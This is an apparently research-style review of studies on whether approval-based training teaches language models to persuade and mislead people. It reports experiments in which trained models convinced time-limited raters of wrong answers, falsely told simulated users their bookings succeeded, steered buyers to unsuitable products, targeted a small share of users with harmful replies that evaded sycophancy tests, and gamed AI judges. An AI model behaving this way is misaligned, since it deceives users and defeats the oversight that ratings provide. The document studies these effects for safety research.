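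If quality and distance vary independently, the sign of ρ is the sign of

D·σ_q² − c·Q·σ_d²

where D and Q are the average distance and quality, and σ_d and σ_q are their standard deviations. Take an average quality of 5 with a standard deviation of 1. If the chatbot has an instruction to argue for the tax from about 40 points away, ρ becomes negative only when the standard deviation of the distance exceeds 12.6 points. In ordinary use, where its replies are about 10 points from the user's view, 6.3 points are enough. Developers mostly collect ratings in ordinary use, where one candidate reply may agree with the user and the next may correct her. Ratings of that kind could teach a model the wrong lesson about opponents even if ratings of openly persuasive replies would teach it the right one.

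An average near zero, such as O'Keefe's, could therefore hide a positive correlation among sympathetic people and a negative one among opponents. People's own explanations give more reason to trust ratings. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations in which AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, asked participants who had started out believing a theory, and whose belief had fallen, what they had found persuasive. Criticism of the AI appeared in 22% of the answers from people whose belief fell by 20 points or less, and in 6% of those from people whose belief fell further. But this again compares people rather than messages. Participants also gave their explanations after changing their answers, and may have wanted to justify the change.

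### Which ratings follow a change of opinion

Questions other than "Which reply do you prefer?" may have a higher ρ. The 2026 experiments that limited an AI to the length and speed of human debaters' messages offer a test, because the limit cut the AI's effect on opinions by 4.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also had participants rate their conversation partner on several scales from 0 to 100. With the limit in place, ratings of the strength of the partner's arguments and of how much participants had learned each fell by about 11.8 points. Ratings of feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4, while ratings of how human the partner seemed rose by 7.5.

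The researchers conclude that the limit mainly reduced the information people received, rather than warmth or rapport. Training that chose between the two versions by people's ratings of arguments, learning, understanding or even enjoyment would have favored the more persuasive one. Only ratings of how human each version seemed would have led to the opposite choice. But this is a single comparison, and the versions differed greatly in length and speed. Between two replies of the same length, enjoyment might not predict persuasion at all, as the political experiments with agreeable chatbots suggest.

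*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, also provides evidence for the question about learning. In its second study, how much people said they had learned had a correlation of 0.85 with how far attitudes changed. This appears to compare persuasion strategies rather than people, because the same analysis found a correlation of −0.16 with changes in behaviour and a p-value of 0.70, which fit together only if there were about eight data points. It is therefore closer to the kind of correlation O'Keefe asks for. At 0.85, the strategy that people said taught them more would be the more persuasive of two about 82% of the time. Each data point averages many people's answers, so one rater's answer about one reply would be a much noisier guide, but a preference model also learns from many raters, which removes some of that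 noise.

A developer who asked raters which reply taught them more, probably to make a chatbot more helpful, could also be training it fairly efficiently to persuade, without rewarding accuracy. In the 2026 experiments, false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people's sense of having learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with changes of opinion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's impression that their partner had lied or made things up. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Raters who can't tell true claims from false ones would reward a model for making more claims, whether or not they were true.

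Answers to specific questions may also reflect a general impression. The AI raised more money for Save the Children than professional canvassers did, and people rated it higher on all 14 questions about how it had tried to persuade them, such as by stirring their emotions or helping them plan a donation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the higher ratings may partly come from a general sense of having been convinced. If so, being persuaded can raise a person's ratings, and even answers to a vague question would be somewhat related to belief change.

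That connection may not extend to what people do. In the study of political actions, strategies that left people feeling better informed were no better at getting them to act (−0.16), and a similar analysis of petition signing in the first study found −0.15. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for changing behaviour. A model trained on how much people felt they had learned would probably become better at shifting opinions, but might become no better at getting people to sign petitions.

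## When does winning approval depend on changing the rater's mind?

Ratings are a weak guide to which messages change minds, but they are a much better guide when raters judge only whether an answer is right, because raters then approve of an answer only if they believe it. Training on such approval partly trains a model to give answers that people believe, and this is the strongest case for expecting it to become skilled at persuasion.

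### Taste, agreement and belief

Suppose three people are rating a chatbot's replies. A son asks for a birthday poem for his mother and picks the poem he likes better. A shopkeeper asks about the drinks tax and picks the reply that takes her side. A tenant asks whether her sixty-page lease lets her sublet a room. She doesn't have time to read it, so she picks the reply she thinks is correct.

The son's choice reflects his taste, and the model had nothing to convince him of. The shopkeeper's choice reflects an opinion she already held. The tenant didn't know whether she could sublet and now thinks she can, so her approval is evidence that the reply changed a belief. The model could have won her approval by finding the right clause or by giving a wrong answer that convinced her.

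Some arithmetic shows which of these pays better. Let c be the share of the model's answers that are right, a the share of right answers that raters approve, and w the share of wrong answers they approve. The approval rate is

c·a + (1 − c)·w

If half the answers are right, and raters approve 70% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, the overall approval rate is 55%. Each extra point of accuracy adds only 0.3 points of approval, because raters would have approved many of the wrong answers anyway. Each extra point in the approval rate for wrong answers adds 0.5. The model could therefore gain six points of approval either by becoming 20 points more accurate or by making its wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 52% of them. If raters could check every answer at a glance, they would approve all the right answers and none of the wrong ones, so only greater accuracy would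 raise approval.

### Readers and programmers with a time limit

The main experiment on people in the tenant's position comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024). It used models with about seven billion parameters, which are small by today's standards.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. At an ordinary reading speed, they could read perhaps a fifth of the passage in that time. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct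 judgements, so their approval should reflect what they believed rather than what they enjoyed.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different preference model. One preference model had learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, the other from users' votes on Chatbot Arena. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how the raters checked programs. People then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which was which.

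| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Raters' judgements that were mistaken | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Because accuracy barely changed, we can work out how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Each wrong answer that raters newly approve adds one approval and one rater mistake, while each right answer they newly approve adds one approval and removes one mistake. The rise in approved wrong answers is therefore half the sum of the rises in approvals and mistakes. That is 8.4 points of the 9.4-point rise in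 approval for the model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and the whole rise for programming. With the other reading model, approval of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approval of right ones fell by 4.8, so the training also left raters less able to recognise a correct answer.

The raters also became more confident in some of these mistakes. On the reading task, they more often reported 100% confidence in a wrong answer. The programmers mostly moved to 75%, perhaps because they knew how easy it is to miss a bug. These percentages are rough, since the payments discouraged raters from choosing 50%. Carelessness doesn't explain the change, because readers used their full three minutes with both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

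As a comparison, the researchers trained models on whether their answers were right. Accuracy rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and raters accepted far fewer wrong answers than they did after the approval-style training. The reading model picked better answers but explained them poorly, and many raters said they were unsure. Only the approval-style reward had taught the model to convince raters that its answers were right.

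### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, re-examined the code and found serious problems. The training software had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, which made 86% to 88% of the questions impossible to answer, according to a GPT-4o comparison of the full and shortened versions. The preference model was never given the story, so it could not reward answers for being correct. In their rerun of the original set-up, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

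In terms of the formula, the model could not raise c, and it was rewarded no more for a right answer than for a wrong one. It could only learn to argue well for whichever answer it had picked.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could fit it, and let that model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Part of the original pattern therefore depended on the older model or how they had prompted it.

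The critics reran only the version trained on Chatbot Arena votes and didn't repeat the study with human raters, so nobody knows whether people would accept fewer wrong answers from the repaired model. About a third of the programming problems had also lost some of their text. In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, they say they would be somewhat surprised if the missing text explained most of the programming result. The same post includes a reply from the original team, who argue that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that a preference model that doesn't see the story stands in for real raters, who can't check a long article in the time they have.

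The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary approval training has this effect. The version it overturned is also the one most like commercial practice, since the model learned from the votes of ordinary users. But people in the original experiment did accept more wrong answers. This still supports the narrower finding that a model rewarded for seeming right can learn to convince people when it has no way of getting the answer right.

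That condition may be more common in politics than in reading tests. For example, neither the shopkeeper nor a paid rater could check a prediction that a drinks tax will put her shop out of business. The flawed experiment might resemble that situation more closely than the repaired one does.

### Simulated customers and users

Two other studies replaced the raters with language models playing the part of users. This let the researchers vary what the user could see.

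*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sets up a shop where the chatbot knows each product's features and the customer has to ask about them. The customer scores 0 if she buys nothing, −1 if she buys something that lacks the feature she needs, and up to 1 if she gets a suitable product at the lowest price. Suppose she needs a television with 8K resolution, and the chatbot leaves her 90% sure that a particular set has it. If no suitable set costs less, she expects a score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 from buying it, and she rates the chat highly. If the set doesn't have 8K, she actually scores −1. Because she rates the chat before she finds out, the chatbot can raise her rating by making her more confident that the set has 8K, whether or not it does.

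When Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on ratings that simulated customers gave before learning how their purchases turned out, satisfaction rose steadily, but the real benefit fell until customers were worse off than if they had bought nothing. When the customers learned the outcome before rating the chat, satisfaction and benefit both rose.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in several settings. (Carroll later helped write the critique of the reading experiment, which accepts that training on user feedback can lead to manipulation and deception.) When users asked about politics, the model learned to agree more strongly with the opinion their question implied. As with the shopkeeper, training taught the model nothing about changing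 these users' minds.

In another setting, users wanted to book a flight or something similar, but the booking system returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to rate the chatbot badly when it admitted the failure. After training, it often told them that the booking had gone through, and they believed it. The training method was the same as in the political setting, where users wanted agreement and could see whether the chatbot gave it. Here, users had only the chatbot's word that they had a booking.

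A third setting came closer to changing someone's mind. Users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as smoking for the first time. If they did it, the simulation made them enjoy it, which could raise their later ratings. After training, many more of them went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, and the users were undecided rather than opposed. Still, the result suggests that approval can reward a model for changing a person's decision if the person gives the rating after acting on that decision.

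When only 2% of the users in a counselling setting rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with the rest. Standard tests of sycophancy hardly detected the change. A company that tested only average behaviour could therefore miss harmful behaviour that its model had learned from users' ratings.

All of these users were language models following instructions. Experiments with them show what a training method does with a given pattern of ratings, but not how often real people rate that way.

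### Training on a judge's verdict

Some researchers have studied persuasion as a way to check the answers of AI systems that know more than their overseers. In these experiments, a judge answers a question about a story that only the AI can read. In a debate, two copies of the AI argue for different answers. In a consultancy, one copy argues for an answer the researchers assigned it, which is wrong half the time. Of everything in this section, a consultant is most like a chatbot told to argue for the drinks tax, because neither chooses its side.

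In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made AI consultants, each assigned an answer to defend, more persuasive without training them. They generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most likely to persuade the judge. The more versions they chose from, the more often the consultants won. The gain was larger for consultants defending wrong answers, so the AI judge's accuracy fell. Human judges answered 60% of questions correctly with no help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Consultants therefore helped people on average, although those who heard one defend the wrong answer were easily misled.

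Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, went further and used the verdict to train the models. They adjusted their judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, to start from roughly even odds, and rewarded each speaker according to the judge's final confidence in that speaker's answer. Because of that starting point, the reward comes close to measuring belief change, though in an AI model rather than a person.

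Training raised the share of cases that the consultants won from 36% to about 50%, but the judge became no more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues then tested the trained models on a different judge, GPT-4o. Across stages of training, the debaters' win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, while the consultants' correlated at only 0.51. The consultants also quoted less from the story and repeated themselves more as training went on. They seem to have learned partly what convinced one particular judge. A chatbot that learned to satisfy one company's raters might likewise improve less with everyone else. But people vary more than two versions of GPT-4 do, so a model trained on many raters couldn't rely on one person's quirks.

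The judge's accuracy rose by four points as the debaters got better at winning. A second speaker widens the gap between a and w in the formula. The researchers found little sign that rebuttals mattered and attributed most of the benefit to the judge seeing the evidence for both answers. A rater who compares two chatbot replies gets that benefit only if the replies disagree.

Later work mostly supports the distinction. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), training on an AI judge's ratings alone raised the reward while accuracy fell, whereas training through debate kept accuracy at its peak. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argued most persuasively for positions they treated as true. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped in only three of five pairings of judge and debater on code and logic problems,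 and it didn't test training a model on the judges' verdicts.

### What a reading question leaves out

Unlike the shopkeeper, the people who judged these answers and programs had no view to defend, and they lost only a small bonus by being wrong. A rater's starting view affects which replies win approval. Suppose a reply is as persuasive as evidence that is three times as likely to turn up if a claim is true as if it is false. A rater who starts at even odds becomes 75% sure of the claim and approves. An opponent who starts at 10% ends at 25%, since odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9. She still thinks the claim is false, so she rejects the reply. To win her approval, it would have to be as persuasive as evidence at least nine times as likely to turn up if the claim is true. When raters say only whether an answer is right, training rewards persuading people who are already close to approving, but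 not partly persuading opponents.

The skill could still transfer. The model is rewarded for strengthening an argument that moved both people, and the same argument could later persuade opponents if they weigh evidence the way undecided people do. It would not work on an opponent who looks for reasons to dismiss it, and the raters in these studies gave models no practice at persuading such a person.

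The raters may also have accepted wrong answers because the answers read well, without responding to the arguments at all. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined five strong preference models and found that they were still biased by length, overconfidence and the styles of particular models. The repetitive consultants also support this explanation. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Khan and colleagues gave every consultant the same word limit and some still persuaded much better than others. Some readers in the 2024 experiment also explained their mistakes by citing evidence from the argument, which suggests that they had weighed its content, however badly.

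Even if style was the main thing that persuaded the raters, they still believed the wrong answers. But the reliance on style would matter later, when the model was talking to someone who knew the subject. A fluent paragraph may convince a reader who has three minutes and hasn't read the story it describes, but the shopkeeper can check one about small shops against her own accounts.

Skill learned on the reading task would most clearly carry over to politics through factual claims, because people's opinions rest partly on them. AI systems seem to change people's views largely by supplying many claims that people can't easily check, so a model that has learned to make such claims believable has part of what it needs to argue for the tax. But the shopkeeper could accept a chatbot's figure for how few shops closed in another city and still oppose the tax, because she thinks her own shop is different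 or because she dislikes the government telling people what to drink. The reading experiment measured only whether people accepted the claim.

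## Does learning to persuade need feedback on later belief change?

When raters judge only whether an answer is right, their approval depends on what the answer led them to believe. Most ratings aren't like that. People who doubt that approval training teaches persuasion argue that a rating carries little information about what a person believed before a reply or will believe next month. On this view, a skill improves only when feedback distinguishes better attempts from worse ones, so a model trained on ratings could practise pleasing people indefinitely without getting better at changing their minds.

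### What a rating leaves out

Suppose a chatbot's reply about the drinks tax moves the shopkeeper from 25 to 40, and she taps the thumbs-up. Another user who is already at 40 reads the same reply, stays there and also taps the thumbs-up. The developer receives the same signal from both users, although the reply persuaded only the shopkeeper.

The missing starting point cancels out when training compares two replies to the same message. If one reply would leave the shopkeeper at 40 and another at 30, they differ by 10 points wherever she began.

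Without her final belief, the developer loses useful information. A thumbs-up doesn't show whether she ended at 40 or at 30, so the developer has to hope that people prefer the replies that convince them. People often do when they are judging whether an answer is right, but only weakly, if at all, when they compare persuasive messages. Approval training can still teach persuasion if ratings carry some information about belief, though the sceptic is right that they carry little.

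Belief change is the right thing to measure, but a single measurement of it is a very poor guide to which reply is more persuasive. A rater can compare two replies side by side, whereas nobody can be persuaded twice from the same starting point. Once one reply has moved the shopkeeper to 40, she no longer starts at 25 for the other. Researchers therefore have to show the two replies to different people, who differ a great deal. The uncertainty ranges and group sizes that Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2026 imply that the results of individual conversations vary by very roughly 18 points around the average. If one way of arguing is on average 2 points more persuasive than another, and one person hears each, the better way moves its listener further only about 53% of the time. Researchers would need about 650 people for each way of arguing to make the 2-point gap twice as large as its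 standard error.

### What human persuaders learn from feedback

Human persuaders offer a way to check the idea that practice improves only what feedback distinguishes. Competitive debaters learn from judges, who decide which side argued better and don't measure how much anyone's opinion changed. The elite debaters in the 2026 experiments had competed for 8.9 years on average, and nobody told them during the first experiment how persuasive they had been. They still changed strangers' opinions nearly twice as much as ordinary people did. Some of that gap surely reflects the kind of person who becomes a champion debater, and the debaters also did about eight hours of paid research on the issues. But practice with feedback on something other than opinion change may well have helped them.

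The 19 professional canvassers in the study had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and canvassers usually find out quickly whether someone will donate. They moved people 6.9 points, no more than the tournament contestants, who moved people 7.2 points after learning only whether they had reached the next round. The comparison is a little unfair to the canvassers, whose job is to raise money, not to argue about policy in typed messages.

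The later coaching showed debaters how far each of their past conversations had moved the other person, which is the feedback the sceptic says is missing. It did little if anything for their persuasiveness, but each debater had only about 20 conversations to learn from. If a debater had opened ten of them with a statistic and ten with a question, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 8 points, far more than any plausible difference between the openings. The coaching result therefore doesn't show that a model trained on tens of thousands of conversations would fail to improve.

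### Skill that a model already has

Even if ratings can't teach persuasion, they may not need to. Pre-training text includes sermons, adverts, closing speeches and campaign leaflets, as well as arguments in which people say what changed their minds. A model may already have learned to persuade from this text, in which case later training only has to bring the skill out, which takes much less information than teaching it. Choosing between eight strategies that a model already knows takes only the equivalent of three yes-or-no answers, whereas teaching those strategies from nothing would take a great many examples.

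The 2025 experiments support this reply. Hackenburg and colleagues gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model only generic chat training, without any ratings, and it still moved people about 6 points. The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, changed which of their abilities the models used but taught them nothing about the issues.

Even the study's main result for direct feedback fits this account. The researchers used their reward model only to choose among replies a chatbot had written, not to retrain the chatbots, so every reply that reached a participant was one the chatbot could already write.

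This reply to the sceptic also weakens the case that approval training is the source of persuasive skill. If the skill comes from pre-training and a short instruction can bring it out, ratings don't deserve much credit for it. People who think approval training matters can then claim only that it brings out more of the skill under a given instruction, perhaps by favouring replies that people find informative. A sceptic can accept this and still maintain that ratings taught the model nothing new about changing minds.

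### What feedback on belief change has added

For the reward model, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to predict, from a conversation so far, how persuasive it would be. They also fine-tuned the Llama models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from their first experiment.

| Method | Models | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, best of 12 replies | Llama | +2.32 |
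| Reward model, best of 12 replies | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | −0.08 |
| Reward model, best of 20 replies | Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 | +0.80 |
| Imitation of persuasive conversations | Llama | +0.26 |

The Llama models gained substantially. The small one rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August version of GPT-4o. Only a little of this gain seems to have come from making more claims. The reward model's choices contained 1.15 more claims per conversation, which would add about 0.35 points at the study's average rate of 0.30 points per claim. The rest must have come from something else, such as better-chosen claims or closer answers to people's objections. This is the best evidence that feedback on belief change provides information that an instruction to use more facts doesn't.

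The commercial models gained an average of 0.63 points across the two experiments. The number of candidates probably doesn't explain the difference between the two results, because choosing from 20 replies should improve on choosing from 12 by only about 15%. The commercial models' replies may be too similar to give the reward model much choice, or their developers' training may already have brought out most of the available skill. Hackenburg and colleagues regard their result as a lower bound, because the reward model chose only between replies written under the same instruction, and replies written under different instructions would have varied more.

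Imitation may have failed because successful conversations are often just the ones with people who are easy to persuade. Suppose that differences in how the chatbot argues change results with a standard deviation of 3 points, while differences between listeners and chance add a standard deviation of 18. Technique then accounts for less than 3% of the variance in results, so the most successful conversations show only slightly better technique than the rest, and copying them teaches little. A reward model learns from the same noisy results, but it is also trained on the failures, and it can find patterns that recur across thousands of listeners.

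At the £12 an hour that the 2026 study paid participants, collecting 56,283 nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000, not counting the time people spent answering questions. A large company or a well-funded campaign could afford that, though sceptics sometimes argue that good data on belief change would cost too much to collect. Most of the 2026 transcripts remain private, partly because transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect could help someone train a persuasive model.

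### A study with the opposite pattern

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, also compared imitation with feedback on belief change, and got the reverse result. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in stages on Anthropic's published dataset of persuasive arguments. The imitation stage used only the claims and the arguments for them, not the dataset's records of how readers' opinions changed. The next stage, preference optimisation, used pairs of arguments for the same claim in which one had shifted its reader more than two points further than the other. They trained the model to make the more effective argument more likely. Preference optimisation normally uses people's choices between replies, but here the training signal was a change of attitude.

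The researchers randomly assigned 835 Americans to five groups. Everyone read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny and whether to give Washington, DC statehood, and rated their position before and after each text. Texts the model wrote after the imitation stage changed attitudes by 0.178 on the study's scale, compared with 0.103 for texts it wrote before that stage. The difference is 0.30 standard deviations and unlikely to be due to chance. Preference optimisation raised the figure only to 0.185, a further 0.03 standard deviations.

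Imitation training helped even though it contained no information about what readers came to believe, and adding a preference stage that did contain this information produced no detectable gain. This fits the view that models learn persuasion mainly from text, but each group had only about 175 people. The data are therefore compatible with the second stage having any effect from a loss of 0.18 standard deviations to a gain of 0.24, and the upper end is close to what imitation achieved. Dalmiere and colleagues acknowledge that a non-significant difference doesn't prove that two versions are equally persuasive, that both stages drew on the same data, which may have left little new to learn, and that they didn't preregister the study. Also, if each score in the preference pairs came from a single reader, a gap of more than two points may reflect differences between readers more than differences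 between arguments.

Another result casts doubt on the Dalmiere study's measurements. Texts from GPT-4, which was told to persuade and given information about each reader, moved people no further than neutral texts did, whereas a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people about 7 points in the 2025 UK study. The Dalmiere study measured change as the final position minus the first, so if some texts argued against the statement, persuading readers would have counted as negative change.

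Imitation may have worked in one study and not in the other because the models copied different kinds of text. Dalmiere and colleagues had their model copy essays written to persuade, whereas the Llama models in the UK study copied conversations much like the ones they were already having. The UK result deserves more weight on the value of direct feedback because it comes from a far larger experiment in which people talked to the model, and because the study's reward model learned from tens of thousands of conversations.

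### Practising on simulated listeners

Neither study let a model practise on people and adjust its behaviour in response, the way RLHF adjusts a chatbot to its ratings. That would take a new conversation with a real person for almost every attempt. Researchers have instead used language models as listeners, which cost little to run and can be reset to the same belief as often as needed.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to argue for a claim. The listener was a larger Llama model that rated its view on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", and the persuader's reward was how far the listener moved. After training on about 2,700 examples, the persuader's average gain over three rounds of conversation rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points, but the average gain from a single message stayed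 close to zero. The persuader also improved with listeners not used in training. Its gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67 points with a Mistral model and from 0.80 to 0.86 with a Qwen model.

The same figures suggest that training mattered less than the choice of models. Without this training, the much larger DeepSeek-R1 moved the Llama listener 1.27 points, over three times as far as the trained persuader did. The untrained three-billion-parameter persuader moved the Mistral listener further than DeepSeek-R1 moved the Llama one, so an easily swayed listener can make a poor persuader look strong.

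Cheng and You asked 45 people to review 149 conversations and judge whether the listener's changes of view were reasonable, and the judgements were favourable. That makes the listener plausible, but Cheng and You didn't test the trained model on people, who might find different arguments convincing than the listener does.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had several leading models try to persuade simulated listeners. They also included a deliberately bad persuader that only repeated one sentence, such as "This proposition is true", followed by the claim. In one case, a simulated listener's belief about internet censorship moved from 0.027 to 0.030 on a scale from 0 to 1 after GPT-5 argued with the listener, but jumped to 0.92 when the bad persuader restated its position. The bad persuader ranked second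 out of six when the listeners were ordinary language models. It ranked last with a listener that Moore and colleagues had built to keep an explicit record of its beliefs and update them by fixed rules.

Moore and colleagues assumed that people would ignore a bare restatement, which seems safe. The evidence that their simulated listener is realistic is weaker. Another language model rated it 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real participants and about 64 for ordinary simulated listeners. But in a comparison the researchers call a pilot, they checked the listeners' final beliefs against those of people who had started from similar beliefs, and theirs was barely more accurate than the ordinary ones.

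A model that practises on listeners like the ordinary simulated ones could learn to repeat itself instead of arguing better. Success with other simulated listeners wouldn't rule this out, because repetition may sway them too. Moore and colleagues warn against using such listeners as a training objective for this reason. Cheng and You's results show that a model can learn from feedback on changes of stance, but they are weak evidence that it learned to persuade people.

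### Giving credit to a single reply

Simulated listeners also help with a problem common to all training on conversations. A persuasive conversation in the UK study lasted seven turns on average, but the researchers measured opinions only before and after it. If the shopkeeper's opinion moves 15 points over seven replies, the measurements don't show which replies changed it. One good answer about small shops may have caused the whole change.

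The reward model of Hackenburg and colleagues handles this by learning to predict which partial conversations tend to end well, much as a chess program learns to evaluate a position halfway through a game. Its scores for individual replies are still guesses, because nobody observed the effect of each reply.

Moore and colleagues asked people for their belief after every message, while GPT-5 argued against whichever side each participant leaned towards. Of the 84 people whose answers they grouped by pattern, 44 barely moved. The other 40 moved a good deal early on and then drifted part of the way back. Rewarding each reply by the change immediately after it would over-reward the early replies and penalise the later ones for a drift that might have happened anyway. A drawback of asking so often is that people may start to keep their answers steady for the sake of consistency.

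*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) avoids the repeated question by using a simulated listener. After each message, the method estimates the listener's belief from the probabilities that the listener model assigns to possible answers. The change in belief is the reward for that message. If a belief goes from 25 to 35 to 32 to 40, the rewards are 10, −3 and 8. These add up to the total change of 15, so rewarding each message separately spreads the credit without changing the overall goal. The paper reports that the skill carries over to other simulated listeners, but that doesn't show whether it would work on people.

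### Is an immediate change good enough?

All of these methods reward changes during a conversation or just after it, but the sceptic's argument concerns what people believe later. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants from their contest between AI and human persuaders. Of the 4,055 people in the three experiments on attitudes, 2,782 rated their views again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

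| | Effect right after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

The AI's remaining effect is small but probably real, with a likely range of 0.4 to 3.3 points. The human persuaders' remaining effect could easily be zero. The AI's effect on donations was gone when the researchers offered people a new choice about four and a half months later.

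At the AI's average rate, a shopkeeper who moved from 25 to 40 would be back at about 27 by then. Changes in opinion seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If people lost 60% of the effect every month, almost nothing would remain after ten months. The two studies used different models and issues, so this comparison is rough. That any effect lasted so long makes it less likely that participants had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

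Immediate belief change can be a useful training signal even if much of it fades. If every reply's effect shrank by the same proportion, the reply that moved people most on the day would also be the one that moved them most a year later. The follow-up offers one test of whether an early ranking lasts, and this one did. The AI led the human persuaders by 5.6 points at first and still led by 1.5 points months later. Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to expect otherwise, because people had less time to question the AI's long, rapid messages, and psychologists have found that opinions people adopt with less thought tend to fade sooner.

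But this compares AI with humans, and training would have to compare one AI reply with another. Suppose an alarming story moves the shopkeeper 15 points and a tenth of that change lasts, while a careful explanation moves her 10 points and a quarter lasts. The explanation has the larger lasting effect, 2.5 points against 1.5, but feedback on the day favours the story, so a model trained on immediate change would learn to tell alarming stories.

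Training on later beliefs would fix this, but the signal would be much weaker. Suppose a 2-point gap between two ways of arguing shrinks to 14% of its size, or 0.28 points, while people's answers vary at least as much as before. Detecting the gap would then take about 33,000 people for each way of arguing instead of about 650, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. Measuring after a month instead, when 40% of the effect is left, would take about 4,000. The delay is also a problem for developers. OpenAI released the August and March versions of GPT-4o less than eight months apart, so feedback that took ten months would have arrived after the next version was out.

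Later feedback also misses people who drop out. About 31% of the participants in the attitude experiments didn't answer the follow-up, which the researchers hadn't preregistered. They found that people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human, and that the AI's lead remained after several corrections for missing answers. Dropout could be a worse problem in training, because the model's behaviour may affect who returns. If a pushy chatbot annoys the people it fails to persuade, and they ignore the later survey, it will appear to have persuaded almost everyone.

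*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) uses simulated users, who never drop out, and includes a penalty in the reward when a user goes back on a commitment, to discourage changes that don't last. But simulated users don't spend the next month reading newspapers or talking to neighbours, so the penalty can only teach a model to avoid commitments that collapse in the simulation.

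## What experiment would settle the question?

A better experiment than those published so far would train copies of the same model, some on ratings and others on belief change, keep everything else the same, and compare how well they persuade people. Researchers have used both kinds of training, but no published study appears to have compared them this way. Existing comparisons leave other explanations open because OpenAI may have changed several things between the two versions of GPT-4o, and Alibaba trained its version of Qwen on richer examples as well as ratings.

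### Four versions of one model

Researchers could take an open model straight from pre-training and make four versions of it.

| Version | Training |
|---|---|
| Chat-only | Imitates ordinary conversations that people wrote |
| Approval-trained | Chat-only training, then training on users' choices between replies |
| Agreement-neutral | The same as approval-trained, with a penalty that stops the model from agreeing with users more often |
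| Belief-trained | Chat-only training, then training on how far replies changed people's views |

For the approval-trained version, users would judge replies to their own messages, as they do with commercial chatbots. Both replies in each pair should come from the chat-only version, because a model can learn to agree with users from the replies themselves, whether or not raters favor agreement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that preference training raised the rate at which OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers when pressured, from 12% to 32%. Almost none of the training examples showed a model giving in. But in about half of them, the preferred reply came from a large model and the rejected one from a tiny model, and the large model gave in to users 22.5 times as often. Training on only those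 pairs produced a rate of 35%. Swapping which model's replies were preferred produced a rate of 0.6%.

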